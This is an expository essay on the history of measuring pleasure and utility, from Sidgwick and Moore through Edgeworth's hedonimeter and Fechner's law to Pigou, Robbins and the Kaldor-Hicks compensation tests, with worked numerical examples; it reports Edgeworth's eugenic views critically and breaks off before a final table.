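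Sidgwick himself raised a harder objection. Adding pleasures requires each one to have a definite degree. A degree means something only by comparison with other feelings, and people can seldom have two feelings side by side in the form each would take alone. The comparison is therefore hypothetical: if Ruth could feel last week's swim and tonight's dinner together, exactly as she felt them separately, she would find one more desirable than the other in some definite ratio. No experience can test that. Sidgwick could reply only that reflection irresistibly suggests the belief and that experience does not contradict it. This is weak support for an assumption on which the whole calculation depends. Ruth may well have enjoyed the swim more without having enjoyed it 1.4 times as much.

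### Objections to its accuracy

The rest of his objections grant that pleasures have degrees and concern the errors people make in estimating them.

Comparing and classifying a pleasure takes mental effort, which may weaken the pleasure. Sidgwick considered this a minor problem because it affects only very intense pleasures, and only if people examine them at the time. They can compare them later, in a quieter moment.

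Waiting means relying on memory and imagination, which he trusted much less. Even during a good dinner, Sidgwick often could not decide which of two dishes gave him more pleasure. With pleasures of different kinds, such as work and rest, or scientific discovery and doing good, he could give no confident answer in most cases. Clear results came only when the difference was large, which is no help in a close case such as Ruth's dinner. (Edgeworth would try to turn the smallest difference a person can notice into a unit.)

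People also judge the same pleasure or pain differently at different times. Sidgwick found it easier to recall the dread before a bout of seasickness than the nausea itself, although he had judged the nausea far worse at the time. Past hardships seem pleasant because people remember the excitement better than the pain. Psychologists tested this kind of distortion in experiments in the 1990s. People also overrate food when they are hungry and underrate it when they are full. Judging only when calm does not solve the problem, because a calm person may be unable to imagine pleasures that depend on enthusiasm or desire.

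Sidgwick's remedy was to make many estimates in different moods and average them. If Ruth rates the memory of one dinner on sixteen occasions, and her errors are independent of each other, averaging reduces the typical error to a quarter of its size. But if she tends to forget the washing-up every time, averaging won't remove the resulting error. Sidgwick suspected that some such bias is always present, and expected the method to give only a rough approximation.

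Forecasts add further errors because a person may change between estimating a feeling and having it. People tire of old pleasures and acquire new ones. They can also change themselves on purpose, but someone deciding whether to spend years learning to enjoy music cannot know beforehand whether the training will work.

Sidgwick questioned whether other people's experience could fill the gap. He considered Plato's argument, an early form of Mill's test, that the sensualist should trust the philosopher, who has tried both sensual and intellectual pleasures and prefers the intellectual ones. Sidgwick answered that the philosopher may have a feeble capacity for sensual enjoyment, while the sensualist may feel only a shadow of the philosopher's delight. Someone who has tried both pleasures may not feel both as strongly as other people do. The same doubt applies to Mill's judges, and a unanimous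 verdict would not remove it if people with a capacity for poetry tend to be indifferent to food.

### Three attempts at a shortcut

A person could consult common beliefs about the sources of happiness, such as health, money, friends and fame, instead of measuring feelings. Over many generations, individual errors might cancel out. Sidgwick replied that these beliefs describe an average person, so each individual would have to correct them from his own experience, with all the errors just described. People also confuse what they want with what they enjoy, and what they enjoy with what they approve of. Their beliefs also conflict, and he observed that the same people who risk their health for wealth agree that wealth brings little happiness. Relying on expert observers instead raises another problem, because most people do not observe their feelings carefully, and the better someone is at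 it, the less typical that person's feelings tend to be. Sidgwick still thought common opinion could supply rather indefinite general rules, which a prudent person ignores only for a reason.

If physiology could identify the bodily cause of pleasure, people could aim at that cause instead of measuring the feeling. Spencer held that pain accompanies excessive or deficient activity of an organ and pleasure accompanies medium activity. Sidgwick pointed out that people can tell an activity is excessive only by noticing that it hurts, so the theory gives them no independent way to identify excess. It also fails to explain why eating is pleasant and getting dressed is not. When people overeat, the pleasure comes mostly from the nerves of taste and the pain from the digestion, so moderate activity in one organ does not prevent pain in the other.

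Spencer also argued from evolution that creatures that enjoyed what harmed them, and disliked what helped them, would have died out. Surviving species must therefore, on the average, find life-preserving activities pleasant, and it seemed to follow that one could work out the way to happiness from the conditions of life. Sidgwick called this method deductive hedonism. He thought it failed as a guide for individuals because the link between pleasure and benefit held only "on the average". A species can survive with some harmful pleasures if it has other advantages, and Spencer admitted that civilisation had badly disturbed the link. Many keen pleasures also do nothing for survival. Sidgwick knew of no evidence that a cultivated man with many such pleasures lives longer than a man with a dull routine.

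In a weaker version of the idea, people should trust instinct because it stores the effects of past pleasures and pains. Sidgwick accepted that instinct is sometimes the safer guide, but he argued that people can find out when it is safer only by comparing the results of following it with those of calculating, which is itself a calculation. He concluded that there is "no scientific short-cut" to happiness. He had already written in an 1876 article that if instinct is really implicit utilitarian reasoning, "it is better to perform the calculation explicitly".

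Weinstein (2000), in *Deductive Hedonism and the Anxiety of Influence*, argues that Spencer's method was closer to Sidgwick's than Sidgwick realised, and that their real disagreement was about Spencer's belief in moral rights that no calculation may override. Weinstein may be right, but the objections to the deduction hold whether or not Spencer relied on it in practice.

### Moral rules as stored experience

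Sidgwick remained a utilitarian because the difficulty of measuring happiness does not show that we should aim at something else. He held that a principle of rational benevolence is self-evident, and that on reflection nothing seems ultimately good except desirable consciousness. He also noted that the alternatives make calculation no easier, since someone who counts knowledge, virtue and beauty as separate goods still has to decide how much of one to give up for another, without a common standard.

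Sidgwick relied on ordinary morality for daily guidance. In Book IV of *The Methods of Ethics*, he treated rules such as keeping promises and telling the truth as the product of long experience of what makes people happy or miserable, although few who follow them see them that way. Mill had made a similar point against critics who said that there is no time to calculate before acting. He argued that people can draw on what humanity has already learned about how actions tend to turn out, just as sailors use an almanac calculated before they go to sea. Sidgwick wanted utilitarians to generally follow accepted rules, but to depart from one where they could calculate with reasonable confidence that another would do better.

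G. E. Moore, who had attended Sidgwick's lectures at Cambridge, doubted that common sense commends things even roughly in proportion to the pleasure they lead to, as he wrote in "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He had reason to doubt it. A community will probably abandon a rule that quickly brings disaster on everyone, but it may keep a rule for centuries if the harm is slow or falls on people whose suffering nobody counts. Laws protecting slave-owners, for example, lasted a long time. The experience stored in common sense is therefore least reliable where a utilitarian would most want to correct it, and correcting it requires the estimates that Sidgwick found so uncertain in Book II.

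### The remote future

Skelton, in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, writes that Sidgwick and Moore had much in common but held conflicting theories of value. Moore was not a hedonist, since he considered beauty and affection good in themselves. His argument about consequences in the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* applies to any theory that judges acts by their total results.

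Moore argued that to show an act is a duty, one would have to show that it produces more good than every possible alternative, counting all its effects throughout an infinite future. Nobody can do that, so nobody ever knows that an act is a duty. He proposed the more modest aim of finding out which of the few alternatives likely to occur to people will probably produce the most good in the near future. Even this is useful only if later effects don't generally reverse the earlier balance, and complete ignorance of those effects is no reason to think they won't.

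Moore thought it plausible that an act's effects fade over time, as events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whichever act one chose. The act's own effects would dwindle to slight changes over a wide area. He did not claim to have proved this, and Ruth and Omar's day at the beach shows why a proof would be difficult. If Omar starts a family with someone he meets there, and they and all their descendants have two children each, the tenth generation has 1,024 members. Their net pleasure or pain could be far greater than the beach's lead of 0.8.

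A defender of calculation can say that the cinema might equally have led to children, so the unknown effects of each choice have the same expected value and cancel out. This reply assumes that the unknown effects are evenly balanced, whereas Moore thought we simply don't know whether they are. Later writers on unforeseeable effects have continued the dispute. Moore's advice was more cautious than Sidgwick's. He thought people should always follow a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised, even when their own case looks like an exception, because they are more likely to be wrong about the exception than about the rule.

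### A criterion without a procedure

Utilitarians usually answer these difficulties by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent should use to choose. Sidgwick held that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the end people consciously aim at. According to Weinstein, Sidgwick accused Spencer of misreading Bentham and Mill by supposing that they wanted people to pursue universal happiness directly. R. Eugene Bales put the point in its modern form in *Act-Utilitarianism* (1971), arguing that a theory can correctly explain what makes acts right without giving a usable way to identify them beforehand.

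The distinction is sound and completely answers several complaints. If a child would drown while someone stopped to calculate, stopping is wrong by the utilitarian criterion. If Ruth enjoys her dinners less when she keeps a ledger of them, she has a utilitarian reason to stop keeping it.

Distinguishing the criterion from the procedure does less to answer the other objections. The doubt about whether pleasures and pains have definite degrees affects both. If there is no fact about how much more Omar suffers on one evening than on another, there may be no fact in a close case about which act produces the greatest total. The choice of procedure also needs to be justified. Chess players, who use rules of thumb instead of working out every line to checkmate, can tell which rules are good because they see who wins, but nobody sees the final total of pleasure minus pain. To show that keeping promises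 produces more happiness than judging each promise separately, someone has to estimate the results of both policies, so Sidgwick's argument against trusting instinct also applies to trusting rules.

The estimate is easier for a policy than for a single act, since a policy covers thousands of cases and people can observe some of its effects. Ruth can still rely on what she knows about loud dinners in general, as Bentham expected, but she gives up judging this Sunday's dinner in particular. The criterion implies that holding it is either right or wrong, but when the totals are close, neither Ruth nor Omar, if he wants to dispute her decision, can find out which. Bentham had wanted an external standard that two people who disagree could both consult. Sidgwick moved further from that ideal by allowing that it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend in public.

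## Edgeworth's hedonimeter and the search for a unit of pleasure, 1877–1927

Francis Ysidro Edgeworth (1845–1926), an Irish economist and statistician, took his definition of the utilitarian end from Sidgwick but was more hopeful about measuring it. Sidgwick had found no way to test whether pleasures have definite degrees. Edgeworth knew that German scientists had been measuring sensations of weight, light and sound in just noticeable differences, and he thought the same unit would work for pleasure. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change in a stimulus or feeling that a person can detect.

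### Weber's finding and Fechner's law

In the 1830s the Leipzig physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber asked people to compare weights. He found that whether they noticed a difference depended on its size relative to the starting weight. Someone who can only just tell 102 grams from 100 will need about 204 grams to notice a change from 200. The smallest noticeable fraction varies between senses and people, and the rule fails for very faint and very strong stimuli.

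In 1860 the physicist Gustav Fechner turned this finding into a law about sensation. Let R be the strength of the stimulus, S the strength of the sensation, and β the threshold, the weakest stimulus a person can feel.

1. By Weber's finding, a change ΔR is just noticeable when ΔR/R equals a fixed fraction.
2. Assume that every just noticeable change adds the same amount of sensation, so that ΔS = k × ΔR/R, where k is a constant.
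3. Adding up these changes from the threshold, where S is zero, gives S = k × ln(R/β).

Because the relationship is logarithmic, doubling the stimulus always adds the same amount of sensation. If the smallest change in weight a person notices is 2%, there are 35 just noticeable differences between 100 and 200 grams, and another 35 between 200 and 400.

The second line is an assumption, not an experimental result. Weber's subjects told him whether they noticed a difference, not how large it felt. Counting the steps of a staircase gives its height only if the steps are equally high. When Stevens later asked listeners to judge directly how loud tones were, a tone twice as many steps above the threshold as another did not generally sound twice as loud.

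### Exact utilitarianism

In *New and Old Methods of Ethics* (1877), Edgeworth brought psychophysics into ethics and called his project "exact utilitarianism". According to Yee's *Edgeworth's mathematization of social well-being* (2024), Edgeworth first showed that "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" could pose several mathematical problems. One might add happiness and number, multiply them, or maximize average happiness first and use number to break ties. Edgeworth took the end to be the greatest quantity of happiness, with number and distribution only as means to it.

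He gave every sentient being, human or animal, a pleasure function:

pleasure = k × [f(y) − f(β)]

Here y is the amount of stimulus, β is the threshold at which pleasure begins, and k is the being's capacity for pleasure. Fechner's law is the special case in which f is a logarithm. Hermann von Helmholtz and others had proposed rival formulas, and Edgeworth did not want his ethics to depend on which was correct. He required only that pleasure rise with the stimulus, but ever more slowly. He also accepted that too much stimulus hurts, as when warmth turns into scalding.

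The shape of a curve does not supply a unit, however. Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), took the just perceivable increment of pleasure as the unit and proposed as a first principle that such increments are equal for all pleasures and all persons. Total happiness is then a triple integral:

∫∫∫ dp dn dt

In this expression, dp is a just perceivable increment of pleasure, dn is a sentient individual and dt is an instant of time. One counts how many increments each individual is above zero at each moment, then adds the counts over all individuals and all time. If Ruth is six increments above zero for two hours and Omar is three above zero for four hours, each contributes 12 and the total is 24.

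Two of the three counts are fairly easy. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth called the number of people "an affair of census" and duration "an affair of clock-work". He admitted that intensity was harder to count because "atoms of pleasure" are difficult to tell apart.

Edgeworth argued that just perceivable increments of pleasure should be treated as equal. If someone prefers one such increment to another, a hedonist must conclude that the preferred one is more pleasant. But then it must contain at least two increments, so it is not a just perceivable increment.

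The argument assumes what it sets out to show. The smallest improvement Ruth can detect in a delightful afternoon may still feel larger to her, when she compares them, than the smallest she can detect in a dull one. Edgeworth conceded that he had not proved his principle. He compared it to the rule in probability that people should treat cases as equally likely when they have no reason to favour one. People use that rule even though it is hard to justify.

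### An imaginary instrument

To make the quantity easier to picture, Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine," the hedonimeter, that continually registers the height of a person's pleasure, subject only to random errors. Its index flickers with the passions, steadies during intellectual work and sometimes stays near zero for hours. A photographic apparatus records the index's height as a curve on a surface moving at a constant speed. The person's quantity of happiness over any period is the area between the curve and the zero line.

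Suppose Omar wears a hedonimeter during a two-hour film. It reads 3 for the first hour, −2 for a tedious half-hour and 5 for the last half-hour. The area under the curve of these readings is 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5, or 4.5 increment-hours. Edgeworth would add the areas for all sentient beings through all time to get the utilitarian total.

(The economist John Weymark has found that the novelist Maria Edgeworth, who was Francis's aunt, described such a device first.)

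The area depends on both the unit and the position of the zero line, and counting upwards from the faintest pleasure doesn't determine where pleasure and pain meet. Yee finds that Edgeworth claimed a ratio scale for pleasure in 1877 without clearly arguing for a non-arbitrary zero.

Edgeworth also worried that an hour by the clock might contain more experience for one person than for another. Suppose one state is three increments above zero and another is two, and thoughts and feelings pass twice as fast in the first. One could give the first state 3 for intensity and 2 for speed, give the second 2 and 1, and multiply, or one could mark the states 6 and 2 directly. He thought people probably combine intensity and speed without noticing, and that the result is no vaguer than the marks an examiner gives for excellence. Examiners, however, can compare their marks with a colleague's. Psychologists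 who began sampling people's moods in daily life in the late twentieth century have had to rely on similar marks.

### Jevons's doubts

Edgeworth's friend William Stanley Jevons had already built a theory of economics on pleasure and pain, but he found a unit of pleasure difficult even to conceive and thought it unnecessary for many purposes. In a passage quoted by Yee, he compared measuring feelings to measuring gravity. Physicists can't measure gravity directly, so they measure its effects on a pendulum, and in the same way one can judge whether feelings are equal from the decisions people make. If Omar hesitates between a cinema ticket and a bottle of wine, the two pleasures he expects are about equal. This method doesn't require counting units of pleasure, but it can't compare Omar's pleasure with Ruth's, a comparison Jevons thought impossible.

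Edgeworth replied that anyone who accepts calculations about his own pleasures has already accepted a similar difficulty, since he has to compare this week's pleasure with last week's and can't feel both at once. He granted that people are directly conscious of increments in their own pleasure but can only infer those of others. But he thought that more observations could make up for their lower accuracy, just as many readings from a poor instrument can be better than a few from a good one.

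As with Sidgwick's averaged estimates, more observations reduce random errors but not bias. For example, Omar might smile twice as readily as Ruth at the same degree of pleasure. Edgeworth endorsed Bain's rule that observers should take identical outward signs to show identical feelings, with allowance for more demonstrative people. But to make the right allowance, an observer must already know how much pleasure Omar feels when he smiles.

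### Dividing a fixed amount

Once everyone's pleasure is on one scale, Edgeworth's theory gives a definite answer to the question of who should have what. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth to divide. Omar's pleasure from x units is ln x, and Ruth's is 3 × ln x, so she gets three times as much pleasure from any given amount. If Omar receives x, the total is

ln x + 3 × ln(100 − x)

Moving a very small amount of wealth from Ruth to Omar raises his pleasure at the rate 1/x and lowers hers at the rate 3/(100 − x). Total pleasure is greatest when these rates are equal, which is when Omar has 25 and Ruth has 75.

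| Division | Omar's wealth | Ruth's wealth | Omar's pleasure | Ruth's pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 11.74 | 15.65 |
| Greatest total | 25 | 75 | 3.22 | 12.95 | 16.17 |
| Equal pleasure | 95.4 | 4.6 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 9.12 |

Ruth would be happier than Omar even with equal wealth, and the utilitarian division widens the gap. Making them equally happy would require giving nearly everything to Omar, which would greatly reduce their total happiness.

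Edgeworth reached the general result by imagining that someone hands out wealth in small portions. The first portions go to the people with the greatest capacity for pleasure. As they get richer, each further portion adds less, until it does more good in the hands of the next most capable group. People with equal capacities end up with equal shares, and the more capable get more. He added that in a famine even unequal people should have equal shares, if having nothing is infinitely painful. (With the logarithmic curves used here, the gap between the shares shrinks with the supply, but Ruth still gets three times as much as Omar.)

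The same reasoning applies to work. One of Edgeworth's examples came from the actress Fanny Kemble, who found that the women on her husband's slave plantations had to do the same tasks as the men and suffered more fatigue. He argued that when people share a fixed amount of work, the stronger should do so much more of it that they end up more tired than the weaker. Suppose two people have to carry 30 loads, and each person's fatigue is the square of the number they carry divided by their strength. If their strengths are 2 and 1, total fatigue is lowest when the stronger carries 20 loads and the weaker 10. Their fatigue is then 200 and 100, for a total of 300. If each carried 15, the total would be 337.5.

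### Capacity and rank

The division of wealth depends on people's capacities for pleasure. Edgeworth had no measurements of these, so he inferred them from the social hierarchy and Herbert Spencer's evolutionary theories. He thought that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution. In 1877 he wrote that no sound utilitarian had ever intended "Mr. Pongo", a gorilla then famous in London, to count for one.

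Edgeworth also applied the idea to human beings. In 1879 he argued that "supposed differences of capacity" gave a utilitarian ground for the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. He wanted the most advanced people to receive the most education, and suggested extra votes for those with a greater capacity for happiness. His calculation implied that people above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and everyone below it should have none. He mentioned celibate monasteries and emigration as ways to make this easier for those excluded. He also warned that sacrificing the present to the future would require "the highest scientific certainty and political security", and said his calculus supplied a general bias rather than definite directions.

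Historians disagree about how these views relate to the mathematics. Peter Newman regarded the 1877 book as the subtler work and thought that eugenics had tainted the later article. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, argues that inequality was part of the design from the start. The 1877 formula already included a capacity for each being, which Edgeworth linked to its place in the order of evolution. Comparing gorillas with humans made unequal weights look like ordinary science, and he could then apply them to races and classes.

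Baccini is right about the date, since the passage on Mr. Pongo and a discussion of Aristotle's "natural slaves" both appear in the earlier book. But the same book recommended equal division between the peoples Edgeworth called "modern Aryan races", because he thought their capacities were close. The formula gives unequal shares only when capacities differ, so the hierarchy came from the capacities he assumed. He questioned such assumptions even for animals, asking in a passage Yee quotes how anyone could know that Pongo did not take a superhuman pleasure in simple sensations.

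Edgeworth's own principle also favors equal division when nobody knows the capacities. Suppose Ruth and Omar are equally likely to be the one with a capacity of 3. Giving 75 units to one of them produces a total of 16.17 if that person has the greater capacity and 13.97 if not, for an average of 15.07. Equal division produces 15.65 either way. Edgeworth drew nearly the opposite lesson, writing that until there was a scientific hedonimetry, people should apply the principle of counting every man and every woman for one "very cautiously".

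### When finer discriminators count for more

A hedonimetry based on just noticeable differences would measure people's capacity for pleasure without any appeal to rank, but it would favor those who notice smaller changes, whether or not they enjoy wealth more. Suppose the smallest change in wealth that Ruth notices is 2%, and the smallest that Omar notices is 6%. Doubling their wealth takes Ruth through 35 increments and Omar through about 12. If every increment counts equally, her capacity is nearly three times his and she should get about three quarters of the money.

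Some later theorists accepted this consequence. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed counting the levels of preference that each person can distinguish, and assumed that a move from one level to the next has the same ethical significance for everyone. In 1975 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived a similar sum from the principle that society should prefer an option if most people prefer it and everyone else is indifferent. On these views, if Lena prefers one wine to another by ten distinguishable levels, and three other guests each prefer the second wine by three, her preference prevails by 10 to 9.

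Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, start from a flaw in the usual argument that utilities are only ordinal. It assumes that a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. But someone who can't taste the difference one grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee can still tell an unsweetened cup from one with five spoonfuls. This limited perception makes a person's utility function almost unique, because equal steps on it have to correspond to equal degrees of noticeability. Argenziano and Gilboa point out elsewhere that the function is logarithmic if perception follows Weber's law.

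Argenziano and Gilboa prove that a weak condition on society's preferences leads to a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference. Roughly, when a change affects only one person, society prefers it exactly when that person noticeably does. The smallest improvement Ruth can notice and the smallest Omar can notice are therefore each just enough for society to prefer the change, so they must count equally. This weighted sum agrees with Ng's unweighted one because dividing each person's utility by their just noticeable difference measures it in units of that difference. In the published version, *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2019), they claim that data on consumers' choices are enough to compare utilities between people.

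The choices can show that Omar overlooks small changes, but not that each change he does notice feels no larger than one of Ruth's. Someone who thinks Omar's changes feel larger has no reason to make society equally responsive to both, however mild the condition looks. Edgeworth's own increments were of pleasure, and a person's ability to tell two options apart is at best indirect evidence about those.

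Training makes the problem clearer. If Lena takes a course and learns to distinguish thirty grades of wine where she used to distinguish ten, her increments triple, and so does her claim to the wine. Her enjoyment may have grown, but probably not threefold. Severe pain raises the reverse problem. If a patient in agony notices only large changes, a treatment that brings great relief may count as only a few increments. Edgeworth himself remarked in 1877 that relief from pain is sweeter than added pleasure.

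The size of an increment is also partly a matter of convention. People do not detect a given difference every time or miss it every time. They detect it more often as it grows, so an experimenter has to choose a cutoff, such as noticing it on 75% of trials. A cutoff of 90% makes everyone's increments larger, and if it enlarges Omar's more than Ruth's, their relative weights change. (In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone made a unit out of how often people confuse one stimulus with another.)

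### Fisher and the household budget

In *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, Colander (2007) discusses both Edgeworth, who held that utility was directly measurable, and the American economist Irving Fisher (1867–1947). Fisher rejected the psychophysical unit in his 1892 doctoral thesis. He argued that an economist needs to know only that people act as they desire to explain prices, and can leave the connection between desire and pleasure to psychologists.

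In a 1927 paper, Fisher returned to measuring utility to ask whether justice requires the rich to pay a higher rate of income tax than the poor. If everyone should make an equal sacrifice, the answer depends on how fast the marginal utility of money falls as income rises. He proposed to infer this from household budgets in two places with different prices, which he called Oddland and Evenland.

The method uses the fact that a family spending its money sensibly gets as much from its last dollar of food as from its last dollar of housing. The value of one more unit of food is therefore its price times the value of a dollar. Suppose a unit of food costs $1 in Oddland and $2 in Evenland, and a unit of housing costs $1 in both.

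1. Take an Oddland family with an income of $1,000, and find an Evenland family that consumes the same amount of food. One more unit of food is worth the same to both. Since it costs twice as much in Evenland, a dollar is worth half as much to the Evenland family.
2. Find a second Oddland family with the same amount of housing as the Evenland family. Housing costs the same in both places, so a dollar is worth the same to these two families.
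3. A dollar is therefore worth half as much to the second Oddland family as to the first. Look up the second family's income.

If that income is $1,500, a tax of $20 on the second family is about the same sacrifice as a tax of $10 on the first. The rates are 1.33% and 1%, so equal sacrifice requires a higher rate on the richer family. If the income is $2,000, both families should pay 1%. At $2,500, the richer family should pay the lower rate, 0.8%.

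Fisher's method replaces introspection with prices and quantities that anyone can check, but it requires two large assumptions. The value of more food must not depend on how good a family's housing is, and all the families must have the same tastes. Even identical spending would not show that two families get the same satisfaction from it. If one family felt every pleasure and pain ten times as strongly as another, it would still buy the same things, because its comparisons between goods would be the same. Fisher accepted that philosophers could properly doubt any comparison between one family's wants and another's, but he thought practical problems such as taxation had to be addressed without waiting for them to resolve that doubt.

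## Welfare economics from Pigou's money measure to the compensation tests, 1920–1950

The Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959) wanted results that governments could use, and he worked without a unit of pleasure. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he assumed that welfare consists of states of consciousness and that there can be more or less of it. Studying everything that affects welfare would be impracticable, so he limited himself to the part of welfare that people can relate, directly or indirectly, to "the measuring-rod of money", which he called economic welfare. Bentham had also considered using money as a measure, but Pigou made it the basis of a branch of economics.

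Pigou's measuring rod of money measures satisfactions by what people will pay for them. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he gave the example of a man with an income of £1,000. If the man spends £2 on a little more of one thing and £1 on a little more of another, he probably expects about twice as much satisfaction from the first. But his whole income gives him more than 1,000 times the satisfaction of his last pound, because the earlier pounds paid for his food and rent. Money therefore measures only small parts of one person's satisfaction. Even then, it measures how much he wants a thing, which, as Sidgwick had pointed out, may differ from how much he will enjoy it.

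Pigou admitted that the boundary of economic welfare is vague, because it depends on whether "can be measured in money" means "can easily" or "can with violent straining". He was more worried that a policy might raise economic welfare while lowering other kinds of welfare. The industrial revolution moved the cottager from his home into a factory, which changed his way of life as well as his output, and an evening in a museum may improve a person more than an equally enjoyable one in a bar. Pigou argued that economic welfare does not have to be a good index of total welfare, because a gain in one part can still raise the total by the same amount. If cheaper bread adds five units to economic welfare and affects nothing else, total welfare rises by five. This argument fails when the same policy also harms other kinds of welfare, and Pigou conceded that harm large enough to cancel the gain would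 make his conclusions useless in practice.

### More income, and more of it for the poor

Pigou argued for two main propositions, both with many qualifications. The economic welfare of a community of a given size is likely to be greater if its national dividend, or real national income, is larger. It is also likely to be greater if the poor receive a larger absolute share of that income.

Pigou's later remarks weaken the proposition about size. In 1951 he imagined two undergraduates of the same temperament making the same tour of the Continent, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels. Each is used to his circumstances, and Pigou saw no reason to think the rich one has a better time. He concluded that above some moderate level, further increases in income may add nothing significant to economic welfare in the long run, though he guessed that many people even in Britain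 were well below that level.

The argument about distribution starts from diminishing marginal utility. If Ruth has £1,000, Omar has £200, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of their income, moving £10 from Ruth to Omar costs her 0.010 units and gives him 0.049, so the total rises. Pigou applied this reasoning only to people "of similar temperament". If Ruth got five times as much utility as Omar from any given income, her loss would be 0.050 and the transfer would slightly reduce the total. Edgeworth had used the same mathematics to argue for giving more to people he thought had a greater capacity for pleasure.

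Pigou conceded that transfers might not increase welfare if the rich and the poor were two races with different mental constitutions. He also accepted that people who have long been poor may waste a sudden gain, but he thought that people develop the capacity to enjoy a higher income over time, especially once a new generation has grown up. He added that much of the satisfaction of being rich comes from being richer than others, and the rich would keep this part if all their incomes fell together. Pigou thought the general reasoning hardly necessary given the figures on inequality and poverty. By his rough estimate, the richest ninth of the British population received nearly half the national income just before the First World War. A survey of working-class households in four industrial towns found that 27% of the children lived in families too poor for a healthy existence.

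The long-run argument makes it likely that upbringing accounts for much of the difference in capacity between rich and poor. It doesn't show that their capacities would end up equal, but the transfer from Ruth to Omar still raises the total unless her capacity is nearly five times his. Pigou's other condition, that the transfer must not shrink the national dividend, is harder to check. He warned that steep taxes might discourage work and investment so much that the poor ended up with less.

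### Robbins and the limits of economic science

Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, attacked the use of diminishing utility to compare one person's gains with another's in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Like Jevons, he held that people's choices show what each of them prefers but not whether an extra pound would please Omar more than Ruth. Economists can test whether Ruth gets less from each further pound than from the last, but the case for transfers requires that her thousandth pound give her less than Omar's two-hundredth gives him. Robbins held that this further claim is a value judgement, which economics cannot establish.

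Robbins returned to the question in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a short 1938 comment in which he traced his doubts to a story about a high-caste Brahmin. An official had tried to explain Bentham's principles to the Brahmin, who replied that they could not be right because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with this view, but he could not think of a scientific demonstration that would refute it.

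In his 1938 comment, a reply to the Oxford economist Roy Harrod, Robbins was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction when he thought about policy, provided everyone understood that this was an ethical assumption. He described the practical implications of his differences with Harrod as "very slender". Later economists often cited Robbins for the stronger claim that comparisons between people are meaningless, but as Mises Wire points out, the comment does not go that far.

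In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), Murray Rothbard argued that "equal" has no meaning without a unit, so nobody can assume equal capacities for satisfaction, even as a matter of ethics. Bertrand Russell had already given grounds for rejecting this argument in a passage that Pigou quoted. All measurement rests on immediate judgements that two things are equal, so people must be able to make such judgements before they have a unit. For example, two people can agree that two lamps are equally bright without a unit of brightness. However, they can both see both lamps, while neither can feel the other's satisfaction.

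Pigou replied that his critics had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nobody can prove that other people exist, he argued, yet everyone is sure of it. Because random groups of people are much alike on average in the features we can test, he thought it reasonable to infer that they are probably alike in others. He claimed only that a given amount of goods gives similar satisfaction to representative citizens of, say, Birmingham and Leeds, not to any two individuals. That is a sensible presumption for a finance minister, as it was for Bentham's legislator. Robbins was right about its scientific status, since it is not a test, but it doesn't follow that policy can do without it.

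### Two ways of testing for a gain

Harrod had used the Corn Laws to illustrate the problem. These British restrictions on imported grain kept bread expensive and rents high until Parliament repealed them in 1846. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, he argued that the nation's gain from repeal exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counts as equal in some sense. If Robbins was right, economists could not recommend even free trade on scientific grounds alone.

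In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor, a colleague of Robbins, proposed a way to judge a policy without comparing people's feelings. Under his compensation test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers and still gain. Suppose that repeal costs landlords £10 million a year and is worth £12 million to everyone else. The gainers could pay the landlords £10 million and still be £2 million better off. Kaldor argued that an economist need only show that such a payment is possible. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes him as adding that whether landlords should actually receive the money is "a political question".

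John Hicks (1939) reached the compensation test by a different argument. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, he compared people's preferences to an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. An economist who ignores the readings and substitutes his own idea of what is good for society is acting as a prophet or a reformer. One who averages the readings has to weight them, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones.

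He therefore began with changes that help some people and harm nobody. Suppose that Ruth would give up to two eggs for an apple, and Omar would accept as little as one egg for his. If they trade an apple for an egg and a half, both gain. Hicks called an economy optimal when nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. He recognised that there are indefinitely many optimal positions, with different distributions of wealth. An economy in which Ruth owned everything and wanted to keep it would be optimal too.

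Almost no real reform leaves everyone unharmed, because any change in prices hurts the people on one side of the market. Hicks therefore extended the idea to any reorganisation that would allow the gainers to compensate the losers and still show a net advantage. An economy is optimal, in this wider sense, once nobody can find such a reorganisation. Kaldor's test compares two policies, whereas Hicks used the same condition to define an efficient economy. (Textbooks often give Hicks's name to another test, under which a change is good if the losers could not profitably bribe the gainers to give it up. His 1939 article does not contain it.)

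Hicks was also more concerned than Kaldor with whether losers would actually be compensated. Although he did not think compensation was always due, he observed that past reforms had usually gone through without it, and that economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a practical means of compensation, such as a change in taxes, and to subtract any loss of production this caused. Some reforms with small gains would then fail the test. Economists who omit that step use a weaker test than Hicks recommended.

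### A gain in money and a loss in utility

Suppose a policy gives £120 to Ruth, who has £1,000, and takes £100 from Omar, who has £200. Ruth could pay Omar back his £100 and keep £20, so the policy passes the compensation test. The last column of the table adds the natural logarithms of their incomes.

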